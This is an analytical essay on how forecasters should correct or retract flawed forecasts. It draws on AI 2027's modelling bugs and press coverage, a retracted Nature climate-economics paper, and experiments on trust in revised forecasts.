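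A second critic, Peter Johnson, found further problems, and the authors paid him and titotal $500 each. All the fixes together moved this model's median, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland first wrote that titotal's points would not significantly move the authors' overall median, then edited the comment to say they plausibly would.

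The authors still reject titotal's description of the model as "bad". They say this sort of thing is normal in a young field, and mention an older model of Davidson's in which better estimates of some key inputs would bring the median for transformative AI forward from about 2040 to about 2030. They may well be right that it's normal, but each mistake still deserves just as much attention, whichever direction it moved the date. If undiscovered mistakes can shift a typical model by two years, or ten, that is a reason to rely less on all such models.

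### The graph

AI 2027 also included a graph of coding time horizons, showing METR's measurements and a curve rising steeply through 2027. The authors think most people who saw it took it as the pace of progress in the story. But readers who knew about the timelines model could reasonably have made the mistake of assuming that the curve came from it. The curve was a simplified illustration that Lifland had meant to replace before publication, but he ran out of time.

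Long after titotal complained about this "false graph", the authors found that it also had a bug. They had meant to make each doubling of the time horizon 15% easier than the last, but the code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier. The resulting curve rose too fast in 2025 but ended up in about the same place by the start of 2027.

In the meantime, Alexander and Kokotajlo had posted the graph with new AI systems added, as modest evidence that events were following their forecast. The authors apologised for the bug but argued that it had made them understate their case. The model's central run was lower in 2025, so the new systems would have compared even better with it. This seems true, but it doesn't help readers who had judged the model by a line it didn't produce.

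The error had a larger effect when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their 2025 predictions in February 2026. Progress in coding time horizons was 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the curve they had first published, but 1.04 times when measured against a central run of the April 2025 model, chosen from the runs that kept to AI 2027's schedule. The December 2025 model would have given a figure between the two.

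The April model still had the interpolation bug, so the 1.04, which reflects a match with one year's data, doesn't show that the model was sound. The authors' newer forecasts don't show that either. In November 2026 they said that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. If that happens, the faulty median of August 2027 will have been closer than the repaired one of November 2029. The repair was still right, because the bug contained no information about what METR would find at Anthropic a year and a half later.

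### A retracted forecast about climate change

*Nature* has retracted a forecast of how much climate change will cost the world economy in 2049, decades before anyone can compare it with the outcome. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published *The economic commitment of climate change* in April 2024. They projected that by mid-century climate change would make incomes 19% lower than they would otherwise have been, at a cost of $38 trillion a year. With high emissions, the loss would reach 62% by 2100, about three times as high as earlier estimates.

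Three American researchers, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, tested the result by removing one country at a time. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 19% to 6% by 2050 and from 62% to 23% by 2100, while removing any other country barely changed the result. The dataset showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000, although its largest actual annual decline in four decades was 0.2%. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traced the fault to the figures for 1995–1999, which had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The economy appeared to collapse when the series switched to another source in 2000.

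The other problem was overconfidence. Kotz and colleagues had used data from about 20 regions per country and treated the regions as largely independent. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, examined the part of each region's growth that their model couldn't explain and found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. For a simple average, 20 regions with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.5 independent regions (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.65)). The original paper had found that high-emission and low-emission futures would become distinguishable in 2049. When Schötz allowed for the correlations, that date moved past 2100.

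The authors first tried to correct the paper. In August 2025 they posted an *Author correction of "The economic commitment of climate change* (2025), and their institute announced in PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) that "the core findings hold". The main numbers moved surprisingly little:

| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Income loss by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
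| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Annual cost | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |

The change in the result was small enough for a correction, but *Nature* retracted the paper in December. The notice, as quoted by Retraction Watch (2025), called the changes "too substantial for a correction". Besides repairing the Uzbek data, the authors had added a control for economic trends, dropped growth figures that straddled two data sources, and changed how they calculated uncertainty. PIK gives only one figure, 17%, for the combined effect of the repaired data and the new controls, so readers can't tell what the repair alone would have done.

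Hsiang described the revision as "changing the setup of an experiment to get the answer you want". The authors replied that every change responded to a point their critics had made, and that the revised result was less sensitive to removing Uzbekistan. The changes may all have been improvements, but the authors chose them already knowing which result would let the paper stand, and no reviewer had examined them. That seems a good enough reason to treat the revised analysis as a new paper, as *Nature* did.

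Schötz, who also works at PIK, thinks the revision still understates the uncertainty. It allows for correlation only between regions within 500 km, because its authors found very little beyond that distance. In Schötz's figures, regions more than 1,000 km apart have an average correlation of 0.66 if they are in the same country and about zero if they aren't. The two sides see this differently because most distant pairs are in different countries, so an average over all of them obscures the strong correlations within large countries such as China and Russia. In a statement to Retraction Watch through PIK (2025), the authors pointed out that they also show how the range changes when they group regions by country.

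In September 2026, *Nature* retracted another widely cited climate paper, which had found that a thirstier atmosphere made droughts about 40% more severe. Retraction Watch's *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on ‘atmospheric thirst’ for calculation errors* reports that the authors themselves found the main problem, an error in how their code handled dates. The lead author said the new figure would be slightly lower and the conclusions would stand, but the changes were extensive enough to need another round of peer review.

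### Rules for journals

Many journals look to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) for guidance. COPE's 2019 guidelines advised against retraction when the main findings were still reliable and a correction could address the errors. Kotz and colleagues could argue that their main findings still held, but *Nature* decided that a correction couldn't accommodate the changes.

COPE's retraction guidelines, revised in 2025, reserve corrections for small errors that don't affect the conclusions, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. Clear evidence that the findings are unreliable is enough for a retraction, even if nobody was dishonest. If the concerns are serious but the evidence is inconclusive, the journal can publish an "expression of concern" to warn readers while the question is open.

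The new version also emphasizes speed more. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors shouldn't delay a retraction because the authors are uncooperative or their university hasn't finished investigating. If settling a credible concern will take several months, readers should get a warning in the meantime. Notices should be free to read, explain what was wrong and, where relevant and with permission, name the outsider who found the problem.

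Most of this carries over to a forecast on a website. The forecaster can label mistakes as mistakes, give reasons, credit critics and act quickly. AI 2027 did several of these things, including marking significant edits to its write-up. A forecaster can also post an interim warning without a journal. The NGFS (2025), a network of central banks that had built the Kotz estimates into its climate scenarios, put a disclaimer on its website when the critiques appeared in August. This gave its users almost four months' notice before *Nature* retracted the paper.

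The journal editor is much harder to replace. Kotz and colleagues considered their changes a correction, but an editor with no stake in the paper overruled them. Nobody could overrule the AI Futures Project when it decided that its AI 2027 model had been flawed but not bad. That judgment may have been fair, but people who have spent months on a model are likely to conclude that its main message survives. A forecaster could reduce this problem by asking an outsider to decide, or by stating before publication how large an error would lead to a retraction. Paying critics, as the AI Futures Project did, helps to find errors, but the forecasters still decide what those errors mean.

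Retraction also has a narrower meaning without peer review. When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its endorsement, and the authors have to pass review again to regain it. A blogger can post a new forecast right away without anyone's approval. A self-published retraction can only tell people not to rely on the old forecast, so the notice has to appear wherever they will find that forecast.

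### A rule for deciding

These cases suggest a procedure that works without an editor:

1. Ask whether a careful person could have found something wrong on the day of publication, using only what was available then. If not, the forecast needs no correction, whatever has happened since. A change of mind calls for an update, and a misunderstanding calls for a clarification.
2. If there was an error, fix only that error and see how far the published claims move. If the main claim survives, publish a correction.
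3. If the main claim fails, or survives only with the help of new modelling choices, retract it. Anything rebuilt afterwards is a new forecast.
4. If this will take more than a few weeks to work out, warn readers now.

The "main claim" is whatever a reader would most likely act on, and a publication can contain more than one. A forecaster can retract a number without retracting everything published alongside it. The stated uncertainty can also be a main claim. If a forecaster gave a three-year range when the evidence supported only a twenty-year range, the median may be fine, but the range is too narrow.

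A wrong input that doesn't change the result needs only a correction. On the AI 2027 graph, the point for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 30 minutes when it should have been at 15, but the simulations had used the right figure. A short note is enough for an error like that, and it's worth publishing because other people may have copied the number. The forecaster also has to rerun the model before saying that nothing changed, because an error in a seemingly minor input can change the result, as the error in Uzbekistan's data did in a worldwide dataset.

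The interpolation bug is a coding error that did change the result. By itself it shifted the median from August 2027 to about May 2028. The model had put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at slightly over half, and correcting the bug brought it below half. By this rule, the authors should have retracted the claim that this was more likely than not as soon as they had confirmed the bug. The weaker claim, that 2027 was a serious possibility, needed only a correction, because the probability was still about 30% after all the fixes. Lifland's all-things-considered median of 2030 needed to be reconsidered but not retracted, since it had never been simply the model's output. He had made it later than the model's, mostly because he expected the factors missing from the model to cause delay on balance.

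The right response is less obvious when a misleading title sits above a median that the forecaster believed and reached soundly. The median needs no correction, but the title needs a clarification that is equally prominent, since the people who most need it read no further. The AI 2027 team's front-page note about modes and medians was such a clarification, but it came more than seven months after publication, even though Alexander's subtitle on launch day shows that the team had foreseen the confusion. A title that states a falsehood, such as "AGI will arrive in 2027" above a median of 2029, would need a correction.

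A forecaster who had good reasons to give an event a 10% chance has nothing to correct or retract whether or not it happens, because such events should happen about one time in ten. A long series of such forecasts can give stronger evidence of a mistake. If thirty independent events each had a 10% chance, the probability that none would happen is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A forecaster with that record should look for a mistake and publish a correction if there is one.

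## How did the press, officials and critics take the revisions?

Most people who learned that the AI 2027 team had changed its dates heard it secondhand, usually from a journalist or a critic. Reactions came in three waves. The first followed Kokotajlo's remark in November 2025 that events were running behind the scenario. The second came in January 2026, when newspapers picked up the group's newly released model. The third came in November 2026, when the group returned to 2027. The dates moved later in the first two cases and earlier in the third, so comparing the reactions gives some idea of whether the same audiences care equally about both directions.

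### "Officially" postponed

In a low-key post on X in November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that the team's timelines, which had been longer than 2027 from the start, were "a bit longer still".

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, had criticised the report when it came out. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he presented the post as breaking news and wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade.

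That was just about true, since a median of around 2030 implies slightly less than even odds of AGI before 2030 begins. But Marcus also wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term and "never was", which Kokotajlo had not said. When Lifland described the January 2026 forecasts to AXRP, he thought Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, a year before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

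Marcus had made a better argument in his original criticism, which said that the future had only a very small chance of going exactly as the story described. The authors would agree. This argument didn't depend on the revision, so it was as good in April 2025 as in November, and it would have been as good if the dates had moved earlier.

His largest claim was that the United States had built its national policy around the idea of imminent AGI, and that the idea had never rested on sound analysis. He thought the White House took its cues from popular podcasts, which had welcomed AI 2027 and refused to let him reply. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read AI 2027, but this doesn't show that any decision depended on it. The report's front page said that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, so officials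 could easily have got the idea from the companies.

Marcus also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods". The wording is Marcus's and may be stronger than Krishnan's own. The grievance seems to have been about the report's name, AI 2027. An official who remembers that name and then hears the lead author say "around 2030" could naturally think the author has taken something back.

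Kokotajlo answered that 2027 had been the modal year and that the medians had always been later. On 22 November, he and his colleagues added this answer to the report's front page in a dated note "to prevent misunderstandings", which began by admitting that they "don't know exactly when AGI will be built". Dating the note was good practice because it shows readers that the explanation was not there in April. In the sentence about medians, the words "somewhat longer" link to a tutorial on right-skewed histograms, which correctly explains why the medians were later than the mode, though probably few White House staff will read it.

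### How 2027 became 2034

The second wave was much larger. In early January 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The Irish Examiner reprinted the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story said that Kokotajlo's team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave the same date for superintelligence and called the forecast a "doom timeline". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the forecasters as "backpedaling".

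Some of the coverage seems to have come from a single Guardian article. eWeek quoted the same three outside experts in the same order, with slightly different wording in the quotations. The Guardian wrote that in one ending the AIs kill all humans "by mid-2030". The Irish trade site TechCentral.ie gave this as "by the mid-2030s", which looks like a copying mistake. So the number of headlines is a poor guide to how many journalists had looked at the forecasts themselves.

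Readers of these stories would have wrongly concluded that Kokotajlo had moved his date by seven years. The stories compared the year the new model gave for superintelligence when every input was set to Lifland's median, 2034, with the team's old modal year for a different event, 2027. Kokotajlo's own assumptions were not used to produce the 2034 date.

The gap can be divided into three steps. The table follows the AI Futures Project's convention of treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

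| What changes | From | To | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely year for AGI is replaced by Kokotajlo's median at the time | 2027 | 2028 | 1 |
| Kokotajlo changes his mind | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 |
| AGI is replaced by superintelligence, and Kokotajlo's own forecast by the model with Lifland's inputs | December 2030 | 2034 | About 3.5 |

Only the middle step was a revision, and it accounts for roughly a third of the seven years. The headlines had started from the most likely year, which moved even less. Lifland told AXRP that both he and Kokotajlo now put it at about 2028 or 2029, a shift of only a year or two.

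The Independent reported most of the relevant facts, including a delay of "about" three years, the 2034 date and Kokotajlo's own "around 2030", but didn't explain how they fitted together. The gap between 2027 and 2034 is seven years, not three, and Kokotajlo's "around 2030" was a forecast for AGI from November, so it couldn't have been an explanation of a model released in late December.

Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), was less accurate. It began by stating that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. AI 2027 has two endings, and the AIs kill nearly everyone in only one of them, in 2030. The scenario was published in April 2025, which may be where the mistake came from. The authors also weren't confident that misaligned AIs would kill everyone after taking over. Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance below 50%, and that many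 of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the story.

Several outlets also reported that the update gave no date for humanity's destruction, as if the authors had withdrawn one. But the new model only forecasts how capable AI will be and when, not whether AI will kill anyone.

### The authors' reply

Later in January the AI Futures Project published a rebuttal that accused the press of "substantial errors" and sorted them into three kinds:

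- Some articles implied that the authors had been confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027.
- Some compared the old modal year with the new model's output. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- Some presented the dates that the model's website displayed by default as Kokotajlo's view, although they came from Lifland's inputs.

The group accused the Guardian and the Daily Mirror of all three, the Independent and the Washington Post of the last two, and Inc of the first. If anything, the group was lenient with Inc, which had also given 2034 as Kokotajlo's own forecast.

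The criticism was a little harsh on the Guardian. The text in the Irish Examiner says that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. That isn't quite right, since all the authors had medians later than 2027, but a reader who got that far would not think the team had been certain. The headline gave a different impression, as did the idea that an expert can "delay" the end of humanity. eWeek's caveat was less accurate. It said that 2027 had been "only a central estimate", which suggests a median, and the dispute was about 2027 not being the median.

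The authors accepted some of the blame, since a journalist would have had to search for their old medians and new mode to compare like with like. There was an explanation at the top left of the website that the default dates used Lifland's inputs, and Lifland told AXRP that it was right next to the graphs. But Lifland was listed first among the authors, and Kokotajlo was the one journalists had heard of, so the mistake was easy to make. The group changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs after the articles had come out. It also acknowledged that people other than journalists had been confused.

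The newspapers correctly reported that the forecast had moved later, although the rebuttal was right about the size of the change. An accurate headline could have said that AI 2027 had pushed back its AGI forecast by years. The Guardian also quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, who said that many other people had been pushing their timelines out over the past year. They had, although coding agents were already starting to change some of their minds.

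The group seems to have kept its audience despite all this. In July 2026 it gave Axios the first look at its next scenario, *AI 2040*, and Axios described AI 2027 as an essay that had "created waves among AI researchers and the media".

### The return to 2027

The November 2026 update should have been at least as newsworthy as the January one, since it put the automation of AI research only about a year away. People who follow AI closely paid attention to it. Mowshowitz named it and Christiano's new predictions as the two prominent reactions to METR's report.

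The wider press mostly reported something different. Nine days after the update, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the trade site Defense One, that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Nextgov/FCW, a sister site about government technology, also ran the article. These sites have far fewer readers than the Guardian or the Daily Mirror, but many of their readers work on defence and government policy. Other outlets covered Christiano's lectures in Toronto.

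The November headlines were completely different in tone from the January ones. In January, eWeek invited its readers to "reel in the panic", and the general mood was relief, with some amusement at the experts' expense. The November headlines were alarming. Croxton's headline was also more careful than most of the January ones, because "may arrive as soon as next year" describes the early part of a wide range of dates, while "delays timeline" suggests that one date has replaced another.

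The January outlets do not appear to have told their readers that the authors had reversed the delay. News coverage of the update also includes no response from Marcus or Krishnan. This is only weak evidence that they said nothing, because less than a month has passed and reporters can easily miss a remark on social media.

Marcus could also reasonably say that he has nothing to withdraw yet. He predicted that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term, and the new forecast is firmest about AI research, not AGI. Shortly before METR's report, he said that GPT-6 Astra's record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 169 compared with a previous best of 163, didn't suggest a break in the trend. METR's measurements at Anthropic have since cast doubt on that reading. He also wrote that AGI was "NOT in fact coming" before 2029 and cited Kokotajlo's revision as support. Kokotajlo has now revised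 his forecast in the other direction, so Marcus can no longer cite it as support.

The difference in coverage may be partly because a forecaster who postpones a predicted catastrophe makes a simple story, while one who then moves the date forward again is harder to explain to readers who remember the first story. The November update also had to compete for attention with METR's report and Christiano's warnings. The January coverage spread partly because outlets repeated one another, so it may have been large mainly because the Guardian happened to run the story. One comparison isn't enough to show that the press prefers delays, but someone who relied on general newspapers could easily have heard about the delay and missed the later move back.

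### The date that stayed in circulation

The 2034 date was still appearing in new articles nine months later. On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that in January Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030. The article also gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence, which might have alerted a careful reader to the error.

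By the time Voss's article appeared, even an accurate account of the January forecasts would have been out of date. In April, the AI Futures Project had announced that both forecasters' dates had moved earlier, with Kokotajlo's AGI median at about mid-2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was now November 2027, thirteen months after Voss's article, but Voss told readers that Kokotajlo's estimate for autonomous coding was the early 2030s. Four weeks later, the group returned to 2027.

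Voss also attributed the delay to practical limits on scaling, including energy supply and data centre construction. The authors' main reason was that they expected AI to help less with AI research, an expectation that METR's report later challenged. A reader who believed power shortages had caused the delay would have no reason to reconsider after METR's report, because METR didn't find that the shortages had ended.

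The old date probably survived because someone looking for Kokotajlo's latest view would find newspaper articles first. Several well-known newspapers had printed the old date with the word "delay" in or near the headline. The forecasts that replaced it appeared on the group's blog under titles like *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which don't give the forecast date or mention AI 2027.

The group's own front page had a milder form of the same problem. In September 2026, the link to "our latest forecasts" in its November 2025 note still led to forecasts from January, although the group had published two newer sets. A journalist who followed the link would have found the right kind of estimate for Kokotajlo, but the predicted date would have been a year and a half later than in his newest forecast.

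### Is a title a claim?

If Krishnan's complaint was about the name, footnotes alone can't answer it, but the AI 2027 authors can show that they stated their uncertainty. According to *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the first footnote on the original front page said that "our median AGI arrival date is somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts" and that the scenario depicted something like their mode. Alexander joked about 2028 in the subtitle of his launch announcement, and Kokotajlo mentioned his longer timelines in interviews, including his first about the report, with the journalist Kevin Roose.

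The title also has a good general defence. A story about the future has to be set in some year, and its title can't convey a probability distribution. Nobody would accuse a military planner who writes a scenario about a war in 2027 of promising a war, and this comparison appears on the front page. A government adviser who intends to rely on a report can also be expected to read its first footnote.

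But many more people see a title than read a footnote, and the team wanted those people's attention. Lifland told AXRP that scenarios are a good way to reach a wide audience, and that the public response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thought the name was one reason more people focused on the date than the team had anticipated. Some readers were annoyed to find that 2027 wasn't the team's median. If the year helped attract readers, the team can't treat it as a minor detail.

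The footnote could also have given a number instead of "somewhat longer." Lifland and Jurkovic wrote the timelines forecast published alongside the scenario, and the numbers in it were theirs. Kokotajlo's own median of 2028 was apparently in neither place, so a journalist could have read the report and its main supplement carefully without learning when the lead author thought AGI had even odds of arriving.

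Some people who share the authors' worries disliked the title as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky has been warning about superintelligent AI for more than twenty years. In December 2025, he asked readers of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) to check his account of how some large charitable funders had thought about AI, and the discussion underneath turned to AI 2027. Yudkowsky thought the title had attracted attention in the short term but would damage the authors' credibility, and other people's, once 2027 came. He hadn't objected before publication because he didn't expect that to do any good.

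Kokotajlo was fairly sure that it would have. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project, and "AI 2027" hadn't been Kokotajlo's first choice anyway. In the team's survey of possible names, he had ranked *What 2027 Looks Like* first, *Crunchtime 2027* second and *What Superintelligence Looks Like* third. He later thought only the third would have been better, though its proposed web address, superintelligence2027.com, still contained the year. Another participant pointed out that this title would have described the report less accurately, because only a few paragraphs cover what superintelligence looks like.

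Another reply was that the title matters less than people think. If AI has plainly become something extraordinary by the end of 2027, few people will care that AGI is a year or two late. If it hasn't, calling the report *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped. This is probably right about the authors' reputation, but it doesn't help someone who took the year literally and planned around it.

When a reader suggested renaming the report after the dates moved, Kokotajlo was reluctant. It seemed to him a lot of trouble just to repeat what the team had been saying from the beginning, but he said they might have to do it. A colleague on the project admitted that they probably should have made their uncertainty clearer at launch, or taken the time to move the story to a later year.

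AI 2027 makes only a limited claim in its title, that 2027 was the year most worth writing about. Its authors believed that and had a reason for it. But by launch day their lead author's median was already later than 2027, and they deserve criticism for mentioning the difference only in a footnote, without a number, when they knew people would remember the year in the title. Krishnan could fairly complain about that, but not that they had promised him AGI in 2027.

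Their later titles suggest that they have only partly accepted this. *AI 2040* is also named after a year, but 2040 is the date until which they want the world to delay superintelligence, not the date when they expect it. AI 2027's front page now links to it at the top, where a visitor who sees the two names together could easily mistake the second for a thirteen-year postponement. Lifland and colleagues called their November 2026 post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". That title leaves out the condition, stated in the post's opening paragraphs, that nobody deliberately slows down. "After All" also suggests that the group had originally predicted 2027, which is close to the reading it had asked newspapers to correct in January.

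## What do experiments show about trust in people who revise their forecasts?

Experiments can measure how revising a forecast affects trust in the forecaster by giving some people a forecast that changes and others one that doesn't. The reactions to AI 2027 can't show how much trust was lost when its dates changed, because we don't know how people would have reacted if the dates had stayed the same. Researchers have run such experiments with forecasts of snow, sea levels and COVID-19. AGI forecasts differ from all of these, most obviously because it may be years before anyone finds out who was right.

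### Is it worse to change a forecast or to be wrong?

In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) tested whether forecasters should try to protect trust by staying consistent. They give an example of forecasters trying to do this in October 2016. On a Wednesday, the forecasters warned western Washington State that destructive winds would arrive on Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly shrinking, but they didn't immediately downgrade the warning. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

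The participants were psychology students at the University of Washington, who advised imaginary school districts on whether to close for snow. In each of 24 rounds, the students saw two forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, one on "Monday" and one on "Tuesday". They were supposed to advise closing if they expected at least six inches. They lost 2 points for closing and 6 for staying open in heavy snow, and those who finished with enough points earned cash. After learning how much snow had fallen, they rated their trust in that week's forecasts on a six-point scale.

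Burgeno and Joslyn ran the experiment three times, with 363, 162 and 158 students, and adjusted the snowfall figures to rule out other explanations. The table gives the average trust ratings.

| Did the forecast change? | Was Tuesday's forecast right? | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Yes | Yes | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| No | No | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
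| Yes | No | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Being wrong lowered trust by 0.79, 0.69 and 0.79 in the three experiments, while changing the forecast lowered it by 0.24, 0.34 and 0.61. Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters shouldn't sacrifice accuracy to look consistent.

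The two middle rows are the closest to the choice a forecaster faces when new evidence comes in, between changing the forecast and being right or keeping it and being wrong. In all three experiments, students placed more trust in the forecasters who changed, but the advantage fell from 0.30 to 0.19 to 0.10 points, and the last difference could easily be chance. The decline may also be chance, since the snowfall figures behind these two rows were the same each time. Or it may come from the surrounding rounds, since in the third experiment every change moved the forecast across the six-inch line. In that experiment, compared with forecasters who had been right all along, trust was 0.49 points lower for those who changed to the right answer and 0.59 points lower for those who stuck to a wrong one. If a forecaster's revisions keep reversing what people ought to do, changing might reduce trust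 nearly as much as being wrong.

The experiment is also a little unfair to forecasters who revise, because Burgeno and Joslyn made changed and unchanged forecasts right equally often. In real life, a forecaster who ignores new evidence will be wrong more often than one who updates on it.

The students also made good use of the changes. When Tuesday's forecast was one inch higher, their own estimates rose by about 0.8 inches, but an extra inch in Monday's forecast added only about 0.1. They mostly replaced the old forecast with the new one instead of averaging the two. They also took a change as a sign of uncertainty. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, 23% advised closing if the forecast had changed and 9% if it hadn't. So a revision can lower trust and still make people more careful, and someone warning about a danger might accept the loss of trust for that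 reason.

### Do people expect a moving date to keep moving?

Burgeno and Joslyn mention earlier experiments in which people expected a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction, which psychologists call the trend effect. In one of these, 62 students in Oslo read about a fictional climate scientist whose latest forecast was that the sea would rise 40 cm by 2100. The researchers then asked what she would forecast in ten years. Students who had read that her previous forecast was 20 cm guessed 50 cm on average, while those who had read that it was 60 cm guessed 37 cm. Only 16% of answers kept her latest figure.

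Expecting the trend in a scientist's forecasts to continue is usually a mistake, because a scientist who expected to raise her forecast later should already have raised it. But experts might revise too slowly, and people might be allowing for that. To check, the researchers told some of another 243 American participants that the forecasts came from a computer model. About 68% of those told this still expected the trend to continue, compared with 73% of those who read about a human scientist.

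For AI 2027, this suggests that people who saw the date move later in January 2026 would have expected it to move later again. Their expectations after the November update are harder to predict, because each of these experiments included only one revision. If people extrapolate from the latest move they know about, those who saw the update will now expect a date even earlier than 2027, while those who read the January newspaper stories and missed the update will expect one even later than 2034. People who saw both moves may instead conclude that there is no trend and that the forecasters are guessing.

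The snow experiments give reason to doubt that the trend effect is universal. After an upward revision, only 10% of the students' estimates in the first experiment were above Tuesday's forecast, and only 4% in the third. The students were estimating the snowfall itself, not the next forecast, and they had long experience of weather forecasts and learned the answer after every round. AGI seems closer to the sea-level case, since it is distant and unfamiliar and people get no feedback on their estimates. But *Trend effects on perceived avalanche hazard* (2021), a talk abstract, reports three experiments with the intended audience of avalanche warnings, in which a trend in the danger level affected different judgments in opposite directions. Some trend effect is likely for AGI, but I wouldn't count on it shifting every judgment in the same direction.

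### When official advice changes

People are used to weather forecasts changing, but changes in health advice early in the COVID-19 pandemic were much more controversial. *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) reminded people of these changes, then measured their opinion of the experts.

In the first study, 300 people in Canada and the United States read four short passages. One group read, for example, that officials had advised against masks months earlier and now recommended them, while the other read that officials had recommended them months earlier and still did. On a seven-point scale, the group that read about changes rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 points lower for trustworthiness. Canadians in that group were also less willing to download a contact-tracing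 app, but Americans weren't.

The second study had 1,399 American participants. Half of them read a 98-word message before the passages. It explained that scientific knowledge improves, so officials who follow the best evidence will eventually change their advice. The table gives the average ratings of public health authorities.

| | Advice stayed the same | Advice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise, no warning | 5.30 | 4.91 |
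| Expertise, with warning | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness, no warning | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Trustworthiness, with warning | 4.98 | 5.08 |

Without the warning, changed advice lowered both ratings by nearly 0.4 points. With the warning, the difference disappeared, partly because the warning lowered the ratings of officials whose advice stayed the same. If experts warn of changes and none come, they may seem less expert than if they had given no warning.

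The AI Futures Project gave a warning of this kind and repeated it in the subtitle of its April 2026 update. But in the experiment the warning came from the researchers, and Gretton and colleagues suspect that people might dismiss the same warning as an excuse if it came from the officials who were changing their advice. Participants also received the warning moments before the changes, whereas someone who learned of the AI 2027 revisions from a newspaper may never have seen the group's warning.

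The study also tested only changes towards greater danger, which resemble the revision of November 2026 more than those of late 2025. Gretton and colleagues don't know whether changes towards less danger would also reduce trust, and they suggest that people might be more forgiving of an expert who starts cautious and then relaxes. The study had no neutral group either, so some of the gap could be because consistency raised trust, not because change lowered it.

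Changing advice may also damage trust more than changing a forecast. If officials first tell people not to wear masks and then tell them to wear one, at least one instruction was bad, whereas a forecaster who moves from a 30% chance to a 50% chance might have been right both times. Burgeno and Joslyn also suggest that people may tolerate inconsistent advice less well than inconsistent predictions. AGI forecasters often give both predictions and advice, as Lifland and colleagues did when they published a new date and called for a pause.

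### Does admitting uncertainty at the start help?

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) describes a November 2020 experiment that asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. Half read a confident announcement that it was 60% effective. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things nobody knew yet. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

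Both groups trusted the representative equally at first, so admitting uncertainty did not detectably reduce trust. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version (*d* = 0.34). Their willingness to have the vaccine also fell further, by the same amount.

The uncertain announcement was wrong too, because the true figure of 40% was outside its range of 50–70%. It still helped somewhat, which is encouraging for forecasters whose ranges turn out to be too narrow. But the uncertain announcement also gave a reason for the range and used words like "hopefully", so we can't tell which part helped. And the representative never revised anything, because the correction came from someone else's research.

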